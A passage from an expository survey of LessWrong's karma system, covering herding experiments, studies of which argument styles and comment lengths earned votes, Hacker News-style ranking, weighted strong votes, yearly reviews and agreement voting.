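Two other trials are closer to Gwern's, because they varied what people said first. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) ran one of them at a leading machine learning conference and reported it in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*. For 1,544 borderline papers, they asked either the most favourable or the most critical reviewer to open the discussion. Who went first had no detectable effect on which papers the conference accepted. However, these reviewers had already written their own assessments, while a LessWrong reader could see a post's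 score and comments before forming an opinion.

Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, placed comments under a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts, which reached about a million people. Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and clicks by 15 to 43%, while supportive ones had little effect. Criticism may therefore bring in more participants, including some who want to defend the post. Boxo had similarly suggested in the 2012 chat that any comment about voting might remind people to vote, in either direction. Gwern recorded only net scores, so his data cannot show whether this happened.

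Simulated readers cannot yet replace real ones in such trials. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), a language model correctly predicted that an early upvote would attract more upvotes. But when it played 12 readers in turn, it upvoted the comment every time, whether the starting score was 1, 0 or −1.

### A small site whose members know one another

Reddit's 11% average increase probably overstates what an early upvote did for a typical LessWrong post. It came largely from posts that reached hundreds or thousands of points, while the highest score in Gwern's sample was 120. Regular LessWrong readers could also follow new posts in order of date, which limited how much an upvote improved a post's position. Even the 25% increase on the news site would have added only about 5 points to a post that would otherwise have scored 20, which could change the order of two similar posts on AI risk but could not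 make a weak one famous.

Early downvotes on comments were probably a greater danger, since a few were enough to hide a comment from most readers, much as in Reddit's long threads. Users could have corrected a mistaken score by voting it back towards the level they thought fair, as readers of the news site did, but only if they saw the comment before it was hidden.

Familiarity between users could weaken or strengthen the effect of early votes. Glenski and Weninger found that more than 99.9% of Reddit comments replied to someone the commenter had never answered before. LessWrong's regulars recognised each other's names, so they had less need to rely on an early score to judge a post. But if a well-known name attracted the first few upvotes, herding would add to the writer's existing advantage. On the news site, herding varied with whether people saw the opinions of friends or enemies.

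Some LessWrong users also took precautions, either making up their minds before looking at the comments or hiding scores with the anti-kibitzer. This put them in much the same position as the conference reviewers, who formed their opinions independently. Nobody has measured how common these habits were. The trials all used votes of equal weight, so they may underestimate the effect of an early vote on the rebuilt site, where a user with high karma can add several points with one vote.

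## Studies of which writing earned votes

The experiments with random votes kept the writing the same and changed the score. To find out which writing LessWrong's voters favoured, people have had to compare the scores of comments that differ in wording, length or subject. Nobody assigned these features at random, so a style may go with high scores for several reasons. Readers may like it. The software may raise its scores, for example by showing early comments to more readers, which helps styles that are quick to write. Or well-known authors may happen to write that way, and would have scored just as well in another style.

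### Six kinds of argument

*The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) is the largest comparison of this kind. Most of its data came from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Users vote on replies and can also give a "delta" to any reply that changed their mind, so the forum records persuasion separately from popularity. Na and DeDeo collected 100,170 posts and 5.8 million replies from the forum, and about 1% of the replies had a delta. They applied the same analysis to 25,841 posts and 708,807 replies from LessWrong, which has votes but no deltas.

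The team sorted arguments by their wording. One member explained this choice in *What makes for a good “argument”?*, a LessWrong post asking for ideas. The team wanted patterns visible in the text itself, without reference to such things as the arguers' relative power or state of mind. A computer can find such patterns in hundreds of thousands of comments, but the analysis ignores who wrote each comment.

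The researchers began with two standard word lists, one of tentative words such as "likely" and one of confident words such as "clearly". They added two-word phrases containing these words, because "factually true" and "necessarily true" may belong to different kinds of argument. For every pair of terms a and b, they calculated how strongly the use of one predicted the use of the other:

L = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

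Here P(a) is the probability that a term drawn from a random document is a, and P(a, b) is the probability that two terms drawn from the same document are a and then b. Suppose P(a) is 0.01 and P(b) is 0.02. If the terms were unrelated, P(a, b) would be 0.0002. If it is 0.0008, the pair occurs four times as often as it would by chance, and L = log₂ 4 = 2.

A clustering program then grouped the strongly linked terms, without a number of groups set in advance. The researchers added more words connected with reasoning, which brought the total to 1,506 words and phrases in six groups. They named each group after the kind of argument its phrases suggested, and counted each comment towards the pattern that dominated it. A separate program sorted the discussions by subject so the researchers could compare comments on the same topic.

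| Pattern | Typical phrases | Share on LessWrong | Share on Change My View | Score difference, LessWrong | Score difference, Change My View |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal and anecdotal | "seemed like", "never felt" | 23.0% | 29.6% | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Causation and examples | "mainly because", "certain contexts" | 15.8% | 15.8% | +0.09 | +0.19 |
| Relevance and presumption | "completely irrelevant", "never said" | 7.4% | 14.4% | +0.02 | −0.10 |
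| Definitions and clarity | "defined as", "distinction between" | 15.0% | 12.8% | −0.11 | −0.14 |
| Deduction and certainty | "can't prove", "objectively true" | 18.1% | 11.2% | −0.17 | −0.24 |
| Induction and probability | "more likely", "quite possible" | 20.7% | 16.1% | −0.37 | −0.01 |

The average LessWrong comment scored 3.53, so a personal comment typically scored about 4.1 and a probabilistic one about 3.2, a gap of less than one vote. On the old site, a newcomer would have needed five personal comments or seven probabilistic ones to collect the 20 points required for posting.

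Personal comments did best on both LessWrong and Change My View. Either the software or the readers could explain this, because LessWrong originally ran on a version of Reddit's software. Probabilistic wording made almost no difference to scores on Change My View but was associated with the largest loss on LessWrong, while challenges to an argument's relevance lost votes only on Change My View. Such similar software is unlikely to have produced these differences, so they are more likely to come from the readers, the subjects or the writers.

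### Probabilistic wording on a site about probability

LessWrong existed partly because of Yudkowsky's attempts to teach Bayes' theorem, and its users wrote in probabilistic terms more often than people on Change My View. Oddly, they got fewer votes for doing so.

The low score for deductive wording, which includes phrases such as "objectively true", counts against the idea that LessWrong's readers admired careful uncertainty in principle but voted for confidence in practice. The probabilistic phrases are also a poor guide to probabilistic reasoning, since anyone can write "quite possible" without estimating anything, and the group even includes "average person". A commenter could raise an estimate from 30% to 60% and show the calculation without using any of these phrases. Because the researchers built their list from Reddit, it could also lack the terms that LessWrong's users preferred.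 Comments with the listed phrases may have lost votes because of ordinary hedging.

Hedging could also have earned little because hedged comments, a fifth of the total, were too common to stand out. This can't be the whole explanation, since personal comments were even more common and scored highest.

Some of the loss seems to come from the topics in which people hedged:

| LessWrong topic | Average score | Personal | Probabilistic | Deductive |
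|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and morality | 4.23 | +0.61 | −0.30 | −0.22 |
| Money and risk | 3.81 | +0.19 | −0.16 | +0.16 |
| AI and intelligence | 3.13 | +0.32 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Physics and the brain | 2.89 | +0.29 | −0.32 | +0.04 |
| Utility functions and agents | 2.36 | +0.23 | −0.06 | +0.03 |

Probabilistic comments lost 0.37 points overall, but no single topic in the table shows a loss that large. This suggests that they were more common in topics where every kind of comment scored low. In discussions of AI, only personal wording made a clear difference. Probabilistic comments there lost 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so voters apparently neither punished nor rewarded people for hedging their forecasts about AI.

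A comment's topic mattered more than its wording. Comments on people and morality averaged 1.10 points more than comments on AI, while the gap between the personal and probabilistic patterns of wording was 0.91 points. Comments on utility functions, a mathematical way of describing what an agent wants, scored lowest. Readers may have found them dull, but technical discussions also have fewer readers, which keeps scores down.

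Na and DeDeo remark that first-person testimony was popular even in subjects such as physics and AI, where it might seem irrelevant. This finding is too weak to show that readers preferred anecdotes to evidence about AI risk, which would be a serious criticism of LessWrong. The personal pattern includes the phrase "definitely agree", so some of its high scores may have gone to comments that told readers they were right. It also includes "seemed like", which a careful writer might use to mark a claim as an impression.

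On Change My View, users award deltas to comments that change their minds, so persuasion can be measured separately from votes. Probabilistic comments there were 15.4% more likely than the average pattern to change someone's mind, though they earned no extra votes. Comments about causes and examples were 23.0% more likely to do so, and personal ones 19.7%. A kind of argument can therefore persuade people without becoming popular. This may also have been true of probabilistic comments on LessWrong, but it can't be checked without deltas.

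The comparison controls for topic but not for a comment's length, author or date. Length matters partly because the method depends on counting words. The median comment in *lesswrong 260509*, a collection of the site's public posts and comments up to May 2026, has 60 words, few enough that one or two phrases can decide how the method classifies it.

Karma scores from different years are not directly comparable because the value of a vote changed. Said's *History of LessWrong* (2018) graphed activity on the site, including the ratio of karma to comments over time. A member of the site's team replied that this ratio shifted mostly because the rebuilt site automatically gave authors a vote for their own writing and gave the average vote more weight. If people wrote more personally after the change, personal comments would score higher in data pooled from both periods even if readers' tastes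 had stayed the same.

The missing information about authors may be the most important gap. On Change My View, Na and DeDeo also compared 22,493 people who had each written at least 20 comments. Personal comments did well, but the people who changed minds most reliably tended to write impersonally, about concrete causes and examples. Their comments were 32% more likely than average to earn a delta, while comments by people who preferred a personal and abstract style were 28% less likely. The style that works in a single comment may differ from the one successful writers usually use. Na and DeDeo didn't report the same comparison for LessWrong, so personal comments on LessWrong may have scored well partly because popular members wrote more of them.

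### Did longer comments earn more votes?

In 2015 the founders of Omnilibrium, an experimental discussion site, used LessWrong's data to study how the length of comments related to their votes. For Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, the average number of upvotes rose almost linearly with length. For the site's top ten contributors over the previous 30 days, taken together, it rose only slightly, and quite a few other users did worse with longer comments. Most users, including Yudkowsky and Alexander, also got more downvotes when they wrote at length. The founders concluded that readers welcomed long comments that were interesting and punished the rest. For most users, length explained no more than 20% of the variation in votes.

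Their graphs combined hundreds or thousands of comments into each point, which hid how widely the votes varied. A reader who complained about this received the data for about 3,100 comments by Yudkowsky and 1,400 by Alexander. Yudkowsky's median comment was only about 200 characters, and Alexander's was about 450. The reader fitted separate curves to upvotes and downvotes, first using the mean and then the median. In both cases, longer comments brought Alexander considerably more upvotes and Yudkowsky somewhat more, while downvotes hardly rose. The data had no dates, so the reader had to assume that nothing had changed over the years.

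The reanalysis is more informative than a comparison across many authors because an author's fame alone can't explain why his long comments scored higher than his short ones. But it doesn't show that a newcomer would have gained by writing more. One participant in the discussion suggested that people were more willing to read a long comment from someone with a reputation for insight. People also tend to write more when they have more to say, so voters may have been rewarding the content rather than the length.

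Another participant pointed out that pooling several authors can even reverse the true relationship. Suppose two people each write 100 comments. The popular one usually writes long comments and the unpopular one usually writes short ones:

| Author | Short comments | Average score | Long comments | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 20 | 10 | 80 | 8 |
| Unpopular | 80 | 3 | 20 | 1 |
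| Both together | 100 | 4.4 | 100 | 6.6 |

Each of them scores two points higher with short comments, yet in the combined data long comments score 2.2 points higher. The same could happen with personal wording, or with any other style that popular authors favour. One way to avoid the problem is to compare the same article's karma on two sites, as *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma* did for LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Another, which a participant proposed in 2015, is to have people write a long and a short version of the same comment and show each version to different readers.

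Some users wanted to act on the correlation immediately. One suggested that the software should warn people whose comments were under 500 characters and deduct a point of karma if they posted anyway. Another user replied with a short objection padded with nonsense, to show how people would respond to such a rule.

Writers cared about replies as well as votes. *Experiment changing minds vs preaching to the choir*, by the people behind Omnilibrium, reported that LessWrong posts with a score of −1 attracted an average of 20.1 comments, compared with 9.3 for posts with a score of 1. They inferred that the easiest way to get replies was to write something most readers disliked. A critic objected that the count included long digressions that had little to do with the post. If the pattern is real, writers who wanted discussion had reason to post different things from writers who wanted karma.

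### What writers thought earned karma

One regular user of the old site listed, from memory, what seemed to earn votes. According to this user, the easiest method was to comment as soon as a post appeared and point out its most obvious flaw, briefly and respectfully. This usually earned between 2 and 14 points. After the first wave of quick replies, only longer comments had much chance of a high score. Replying to well-known users helped because more people would read the exchange. Self-deprecation also helped. It made up most of the user's best post and best comment, which had each scored over 20.

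This list reflects the influence of readers' tastes, the software and famous names. Self-deprecation presumably worked because readers liked it, which is consistent with the high scores for personal wording. A quick reply had an advantage whatever its style, and a reply to a famous user reached that person's audience. Other users' experiences didn't fit any simple rule. One said their highest-scoring comments were "huge walls of text", while another had earned four times as much karma from a second-hand joke, barely relevant to the discussion, as from anything else they had written.

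In November 2025, the LessWrong moderator Ruby took part in Inkhaven, an event whose residents had to publish a blog post every day for a month. Ruby reported in *Ruby’s Inkhaven Retrospective* that the posts intended as serious intellectual contributions, a series on how differences in people's thinking lead them to reason badly, had flopped. Posts that Ruby considered filler, such as one on the difficulty of motorsport, did much better. An older post that took Ruby four hours had also done better than one that took far longer and that Ruby thought more important.

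eukaryote, a coach at the event, offered an explanation in *Writing advice*. Quick posts tend to be short and casual, to make one lively claim about something many people find interesting, and to assume little background knowledge. Laboured posts are often long, formal and full of qualifications, on subjects that matter mainly to specialists. On this account readers don't dislike effort. Writers just spend it on things that fewer readers enjoy.

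Several people gave their own scores in reply or in similar discussions. One had spent about a month of full-time work on two posts about social status, which scored 71 and 36, while three posts that took a few hours each scored 57, 60 and 121. Another commenter had worked hard on six posts, which scored 2, 44, 57, 241, 295 and 336, while a post that took little effort scored 163. The commenter had written the top three specifically for LessWrong's readers. The author's reputation can't easily explain the range, since one person wrote all seven posts. How well the subject suited the audience is a better explanation, though one of the less successful posts had also been written with LessWrong in mind.

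The disappointing posts may also have been lower in quality. Ruby admitted to working out the ideas while writing and to hardly editing, because the daily deadline left no time for editing. In one respondent's experience, more effort generally brought a better reception on LessWrong, and posts at the edge of the writer's knowledge needed more than a day.

A post's score also depends on how many people liked it, and only a little on how much it helped each of them. Few people cared about eukaryote's summary of an 83-page report on biosecurity, but a major funder in the field had read it and was grateful. Another writer had met people who called some of the less popular posts life-changing. Ruby, a moderator, saw this as a problem for the site, singled out eukaryote's essay for wider attention, and invited people to write about what LessWrong should try to reward.

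The event also showed that a post's score depends on what else people are publishing. According to *Metric haven*, the number of posts on LessWrong rose by 57% that month, from 477 to 749, while the median score of nonparticipants' posts fell from 16 to 13. Their posts may have been as good as before, but they had more competition, and one reader complained of fatigue.

### The most popular posts of 2025

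Popular posts on LessWrong tend to be long. On the site's list of the 50 highest-scoring posts of 2025, the median reading time is nine minutes, or about 2,250 words at 250 words a minute. The median for all the posts in *lesswrong 260509* is 577 words, although that figure includes event announcements and covers every year. Short posts can also score highly, although some users believe they can't, and one called it "virtually impossible". Of the 50 posts, 20 take six minutes or less, and the fourth on the list, with 652 points, is a two-minute announcement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote. In LessWrong's list for 2026, seven neighbouring posts with between 230 and 252 points take from 4 to 11 minutes.

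Famous names don't dominate the 2025 list. Of its 50 posts, 44 have a single named author, and those 44 posts have 37 different authors. johnswentworth has the most, with four, and Yudkowsky has one under his own name. Many of the other authors may already have had a following on LessWrong or elsewhere, so the list doesn't show that newcomers had an equal chance.

At least 27 of the 50 titles are plainly about AI. The site's default ranking had, if anything, put such posts at a disadvantage. As AI took up more of the site, its team described in *So, geez there’s a lot of AI content these days* a plan to have the front page, by default, rank posts on rationality or on how the world works as if they had higher scores. The team also considered giving AI posts less prominence directly. One writer later advised anyone who wanted karma not to mention AI, because the front page ranked it lower by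 default. The success of AI posts in 2025 is therefore more likely to reflect readers' interest or the number of people writing about AI. If more than half of all posts that year were about AI, 27 out of 50 would be no more than their share.

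## How promotion, weighted votes and yearly reviews distributed attention

Readers can vote only on posts they come across, and a few people have always had extra influence over which posts those are. On the old LessWrong, editors chose which posts to promote to the front page. On the rebuilt site, moderators have this influence, as do users with a lot of karma, because their votes count for more.

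### Editors and trolls on the old site

Editors considered a post's score when deciding whether to promote it, but they did not have to follow it. Suppose the editors promote a post with 20 points to the front page and leave off another with 60. Casual visitors see only the promoted post. If 40 of them upvote it, its score matches the other post's, and its author gains 400 points of karma because one or two editors liked it. Old scores therefore partly reflect the editors' taste, and a high score on a promoted post is weak evidence that readers would have found it by themselves.

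The site also used karma to steer people away from certain arguments. In late August 2012 it began deducting five points from users for replying to a comment with a score of −3 or lower. Yudkowsky thought trolling had become worse, and the deduction penalized users who ignored his old advice not to answer trolls. It was controversial, and users proposed other ways to deal with the problem.

A reply to a hidden comment needed five upvotes to offset the karma penalty, and few people were likely to see it beneath the hidden comment. Three readers could hide an honest criticism by downvoting it, which also penalized anyone who answered it. The penalty may have prevented some pointless quarrels, but it was the same for explaining to a newcomer where an unpopular argument went wrong as for responding to a troll.

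### Reasons for the rebuild

Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace and Matthew Graves led the rebuild, with Habryka and Pace working on it full-time. According to LessWrong's announcement, they aimed to modernize the code, make moderation effective, and catch up with eight years of change in the community's culture. The code adapted from Reddit had become so hard to work with that almost every programmer who tried to contribute gave up. The site had also had only a few dedicated moderators at a time, working with crude tools, which usually led to burnout and backlash.

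The team also wanted to accommodate writers who had their own blogs. Scott Alexander preferred his blog partly because he valued his independence. The new site would let administrators set up automatic imports from trusted authors' blogs, and those authors could moderate comments on their own posts.

The team was considering a voting system it called Eigenkarma, in which a person's votes would count for more if trustworthy people had upvoted that person. The definition is circular, because those people are trustworthy only if other trustworthy people have upvoted them, but Google's original method for ranking web pages had dealt with the same circularity in links. One critic predicted that groups would collude to raise the weight of each other's votes. Another user thought the calculation should start from a few accounts chosen by the site's owners, even if that seemed unfair.

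Other users complained that karma rewarded people for writing a lot. One offered an alternative formula as an illustration:

K = (U − 3D) × P^0.3 / R

Here U and D are the upvotes and downvotes a person has received, P is the number of posts and comments they have written, and R is the number of times people have read them. Suppose Ann writes 10 posts with 20 upvotes each, Bob writes 100 with 2 upvotes each, and every post gets 100 readings. Both have 200 points of ordinary karma. Under the formula, Ann has 200 × 10^0.3 / 1,000 = 0.40 and Bob has 200 × 100^0.3 / 10,000 = 0.08, so Ann's karma is five times as high. One reply objected that dividing by readings would punish authors whose articles reached people outside the community. Another pointed out that rewarding quantity helped by making fake accounts harder to build up.

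The rebuilt site adopted neither scheme. A user's karma is still a sum of votes, and the weight of their own votes depends on it, so prolific writers gain influence as well as points.

### What reaches the front page

According to LessWrong's FAQ, moderators look at every new post and mark it as spam, a personal blogpost or a frontpage post. A frontpage post should be relevant to the site's main interests, avoid recent events, and try to explain rather than persuade. Personal posts can be about anything, but they appear in the main list only for readers who choose to include them.

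The rule against persuasion could have held back political proposals about AI while leaving room for technical explanations of AI risk. Regular users still valued the political proposals, and "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" came sixth in the site's review of posts from 2023.

The software sorts the main list by score and age, using the same formula as Hacker News, according to the FAQ. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives that formula as

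rank value = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

The exponent on age is larger than the exponent on votes, so every post eventually falls in the ranking. LessWrong uses a post's score in place of the number of votes, and it may have tuned the constants, since it gets far fewer posts than Hacker News.

With the constants above and no penalties, a ten-hour-old post with 50 points has a value of 49^0.8 / 12^1.8, or about 0.26. A day-old post would need 280 points to match it. If the ten-hour-old post had 99 points instead of 50, its value would fall to 0.26 after only about four more hours. Many extra votes therefore keep a post prominent for only a little longer, and votes in the first few hours matter most.

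Curation can bring a post back to readers' attention after it has dropped down the home page. According to the FAQ, moderators choose about three frontpage posts a week that they consider especially well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important. At that rate they would have curated about one in thirty of the posts written in 2024. Each curated post gets a star and a place in a separate section of the home page. The site also emails it to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 in January 2025, and typically over half of them opened the email. A moderator's decision can therefore bring a post to some 15,000 people, even if few of them followed the voting.

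The FAQ also describes the Alignment Forum, a companion site run by the same team, where researchers discuss technical work on making AI do what people intend. Only approved members can vote there, and the forum has its own karma. Its posts appear automatically on LessWrong with the Greek letter omega beside the title. When an approved member votes on one of these posts on LessWrong, the vote changes the post's score on both sites. Anyone else's vote changes only the LessWrong score.

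The second score lets readers see what a more specialised group thinks of an argument, which the old site never did. But the automatic copying also meant that technical AI research always reached LessWrong, whether or not the site's other readers wanted it. Ruby, who wrote the FAQ, was pressing for an easy way to filter out this research.

### Votes with different weights

Since 2018 users have been able to choose between a normal vote and a strong vote, which they cast by holding down the button. A normal vote counts for one point, or two if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. jimrandomh, one of the site's developers, lists the weights of strong votes:

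| Voter's karma | Strong vote | Voter's karma | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

Suppose five newcomers with no karma strongly downvote a comment and one person strongly upvotes it. If all votes counted equally, the comment's score would change by −4. Under LessWrong's weighting, it changes by +1 if the upvoter has 1,000 karma, +5 if they have 25,000, and +11 if they have 500,000.

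Most of the inequality in vote weight is between newcomers and moderately established users. A strong vote's weight rises from 1 to 6 over the first 1,000 points of karma, but only from 6 to 16 as karma grows from 1,000 to 500,000. A writer whose posts each score 16, the median shortly before Inkhaven, needs 63 posts to reach 1,000 karma, but two of the highest-scoring posts of 2025 would be enough.

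The main defence of weighting is that it keeps newcomers from outvoting the regulars. When a post becomes popular elsewhere, many people may register at once, and with equal votes they could outnumber the regulars the same day. Weighting also makes fake accounts less useful, because twenty new ones can add only 20 points, which two users with 25,000 karma each can cancel.

While the team was testing the system, a developer also argued that if a score only counted how many people liked a post, writers would aim for posts that went viral or offended nobody, as they do on much of the internet. The team wanted scores to show what thoughtful people considered good. Weighting votes by karma does this only if karma identifies thoughtful people, but users earn karma from the same votes that weighting is supposed to improve.

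At first, the software gave every comment its author's strong upvote. One user soon complained that, because most comments attract few votes, a typical score reflected who had written a comment more than what anyone else thought of it. LessWrong's *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) announced that comments would start with only a normal upvote from their authors. Posts kept the strong upvote, so a new post by someone with 25,000 karma started with 10 points and a newcomer's post with 1. On Hacker News, the "− 1" in the ranking formula removes the author's own vote. If LessWrong kept that part unchanged, the newcomer's post would start with a value of zero and the other post with an advantage.

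Another user noticed that strong votes from prominent people were hardly anonymous, because a sudden change of ten points in a small conversation gave them away. The user was therefore reluctant to cast them and suggested a limit of about five points. People were asked to save strong votes for special cases, but nothing stopped them from using one every time, so those who ignored the request gained influence relative to those who complied. Readers could also no longer tell how many people liked a post. One guessed that a score of 100 might represent anywhere from 10 to 50 voters.

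### The dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum

The Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers, runs the same software, and its users had the same argument. *Revisiting the karma system* warned that weighting would increase groupthink. The people with the most karma tend to be the most active and therefore the most committed, so they're likely to share the community's beliefs already, and heavier votes add to the advantage their views would have anyway. The post's writer had a five-point strong vote after publishing fewer than a dozen top-level posts, and thought this was far too much.

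*Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* set off a similar discussion, in which one participant was alarmed that insiders had up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders. The actual gap on that forum was smaller, because nobody there had 25,000 karma at the time. According to totals quoted in the post, the top user had 16,729 karma, two and a half times the twelfth user's 6,677, but the top user's strong vote was worth 9 points and the twelfth user's was worth 8.

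The flattened scale therefore stops any one person from dominating, but it does much less to prevent groupthink, in which many people vote alike. Suppose 30 regulars with 1,000 karma each strongly upvote a post that defends the community's usual view, and 100 newcomers with no karma strongly upvote a reply post that attacks it. Each regular's vote adds six points and each newcomer's adds one, so the first post gets 180 points and the second gets 100.

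Weighting also made scores from different years hard to compare. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant in *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* recalled that scores rose sharply around December 2018, soon after weighted votes arrived, and that nobody had adjusted the old votes. An old comment with 13 votes might still have 13 points, while normal upvotes from 13 users with at least 1,000 karma would now add 26. Growth in the number of readers also raises scores. For both reasons, a list of LessWrong's highest-scoring posts would favour recent ones and exaggerate how much more popular AI posts have become since the site's early years.

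### The yearly review

LessWrong's yearly review asks users to judge posts again after at least a year. This should reduce the influence of a lucky early vote or a passing controversy. The review's stated aims are to improve long-term feedback for writers and to establish which ideas on the site have been the best.

LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that users published 5,330 posts in 2022, of which 579 received a preliminary vote. The 363 posts with at least two such votes were eligible for review. Of these, 168 (3.2% of the year's posts) got a written review and so reached the final vote, where 161 finished with a positive total. More than half of the eligible posts dropped out because nobody reviewed them. The team had paid two people to write reviews, and there were 227 reviews in all.

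The proportions have been similar in other years, according to LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and LessWrong's *Voting results for the 2024 review*:

| Year of the posts | Posts | Nominated | Reviewed | Reviewed, as a share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4,506 | 452 | 149 | 3.3% |
| 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 168 | 3.2% |
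| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | 4.1% |

For 2023 and 2024, the reviewed posts also needed a positive total of votes to be counted.

Few people take part in the yearly review. Pace reported in *2018 Review* that 59 of 430 eligible users voted in the first one. 238 people voted on the posts of 2021, 408 on those of 2023 and 363 on those of 2024, but only 135 of the 2024 voters cast six or more votes. Writing reviews takes more effort, and 94 people wrote them for 2024. The participants' choices have lasting effects, because the top 50 posts of each year go into a permanent collection and the site displays reviews of those posts at the top of its home page.

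Each voter has 500 points and can rate a post as good (+1), important (+4) or extremely important (+9), or give negative votes to posts they think are overrated. The number of points a vote uses rises faster than its strength, which discourages people from using all their points on a few favourites.

The rules have also favoured established users. Only people with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first review. Later reviews let in others, though the review of 2022 required an account registered before 2021, and votes from users with at least 1,000 karma counted three times as much as everyone else's. In the review of 2023, LessWrong replaced this threshold by multiplying each vote by the voter's strong-vote weight. Votes from most long-standing users now count eight or nine times as much as those from a newcomer with no karma, and votes from a few count 14 times as much. Calling a post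 important adds 4 points if the voter is a newcomer and 36 if the voter has a weight of 9.

The review of posts from 2020 provides the best evidence on whether regulars have different taste, because the team compared the results for all voters with those for voters who had at least 1,000 karma. The two top tens contained the same posts except for the tenth, but had different winners. Voters as a whole clearly preferred microCOVID, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19 from everyday activities. Voters with at least 1,000 karma chose a draft report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, as did members of the Alignment Forum, by a wide margin.

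The comparison understates the difference between regulars and newcomers, because the total for all voters included the regulars. Still, nine of the ten posts would have been in the top ten under either count. Giving regulars more weight seems to have changed the order of popular posts more than which posts were popular, and that year it moved a forecast about AI up the list. Counting the regulars' result three times as heavily would still have left microCOVID first, so the team considered giving extra prize money to both winners.

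Regulars have voted for some posts that disagree with the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. His "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" won the review of 2022, but "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" came third and "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" came eighteenth. Both critiques discuss AI risk seriously and at length, so their success doesn't show how voters would treat someone who thought the whole subject misguided.

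The reviews also give a rough measure of how attention was divided between subjects and writers. Among the top 50 posts of 2022, 16 titles mention AI, AGI (human-level general AI), alignment, interpretability or language models, and 17 do for 2023. Many other titles don't reveal their subject, such as "Simulators", which is about language models. Counting the AI posts among these brings AI to about half of each list, close to its share of the most popular posts of 2025. So by 2022 AI was already prominent among the posts that regulars valued most, though these lists don't measure its share of everything posted on the site.

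Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, won the review of 2024 and had six of its top 50 posts. On the list of the 50 highest-scoring posts of 2025, no author had more than four. Six posts is a large share for one writer when nearly 5,000 were competing, though neither result suggests that a handful of people dominate the top places.

One user objected to ranking everything in a single list, because a person who comes to LessWrong only for AI has a reason to vote down posts about anything else, and a person who dislikes the AI posts has a reason to vote those down. The user suggested two lists of 25 posts. That would protect smaller subjects, but it would require deciding in advance how many good posts each subject had produced.

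### A separate vote for agreement

If regulars vote for what they believe, their heavier votes raise the scores of posts and comments they agree with. In 2022 LessWrong tried to separate agreement from score by adding an agreement vote to comments. This vote doesn't change a comment's score or its author's karma, so in principle readers can upvote a good argument even if they reject its conclusion.

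Several people doubted that readers would use the two votes differently. One repeated the old objection that the votes would usually match, and offered to bet on it. Another found the difference between "I agree" and "I want to see more of this" hard to apply. Someone else wanted agreement to affect the order of comments, because they were more willing to recommend comments they agreed with. A supporter of the change replied that readers who just wanted the answer to a question would probably upvote the right one anyway. Another worry was that people would disagree with one click instead of writing an objection.

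Readers can rate a comment highly for quality and still disagree with it. A comment criticising the new system stood at +8 for quality and −9 for agreement. The commenter found this combination so hard to interpret that it made them want to give up commenting, the opposite of what supporters had hoped. In the review of 2024, Zack Davis received more disagreement than any other reviewer, but LessWrong's organiser praised his contribution and said at least one of his reviews had influenced the organiser's own vote.

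These cases show only that some readers use the two votes differently. A better test would compare the two scores across thousands of comments and check whether dissenting comments scored higher after 2022 than equally good ones had before. Weighted votes also complicate the comparison, because an agreement score of +9 could come from one regular or nine newcomers. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the site, avoids this problem by showing how many people agreed and disagreed.

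Agreement votes also apply only to comments, so a post's score still mixes quality with agreement. The reform therefore did least for posts, which get the most attention through moderators' curation, the front-page ranking and the yearly review.

### The rules in late 2026

Votes no longer fully determine which posts logged-in readers see first. In *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, the LessWrong team announced a front page that includes automatically recommended posts, at least for the time being. Readers can switch to the Latest tab, which sorts posts only by karma and age.

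According to *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, the program at first kept recommending the same posts, the ones people were most likely to click on. The team made it rotate its choices and required half of them to be more than a year old, 30% to be between 30 days and a year old, and 20% to be newer. People clicked less often, but the developer preferred that to a site drifting towards clickbait. The quota gives old posts far more exposure than the Latest tab does. It also makes the developers' choices more important, because they set the quota without a vote by readers.

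According to LessWrong, moderators review new users when they first post or comment, before any vote, and may move their writing to a section for rejected content. The team tells newcomers to treat a first post somewhat like a job application. The software also limits how often heavily downvoted users can write, so a low score now restricts future contributions as well as hiding the existing one. There is more protection against the mass downvoting that troubled the old site, because moderators can take away a user's ability to vote and reverse votes already cast.

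High karma also gives users power over replies to their posts. Users with more than 50 points can delete comments on their personal blogposts and ban people from commenting there, and those with more than 2,000 can do the same on their frontpage posts. Authors wanted this protection from tiresome critics, but it also lets high-karma authors remove criticism without persuading anyone to vote it down. Other users can see the deletions and bans in a public log.

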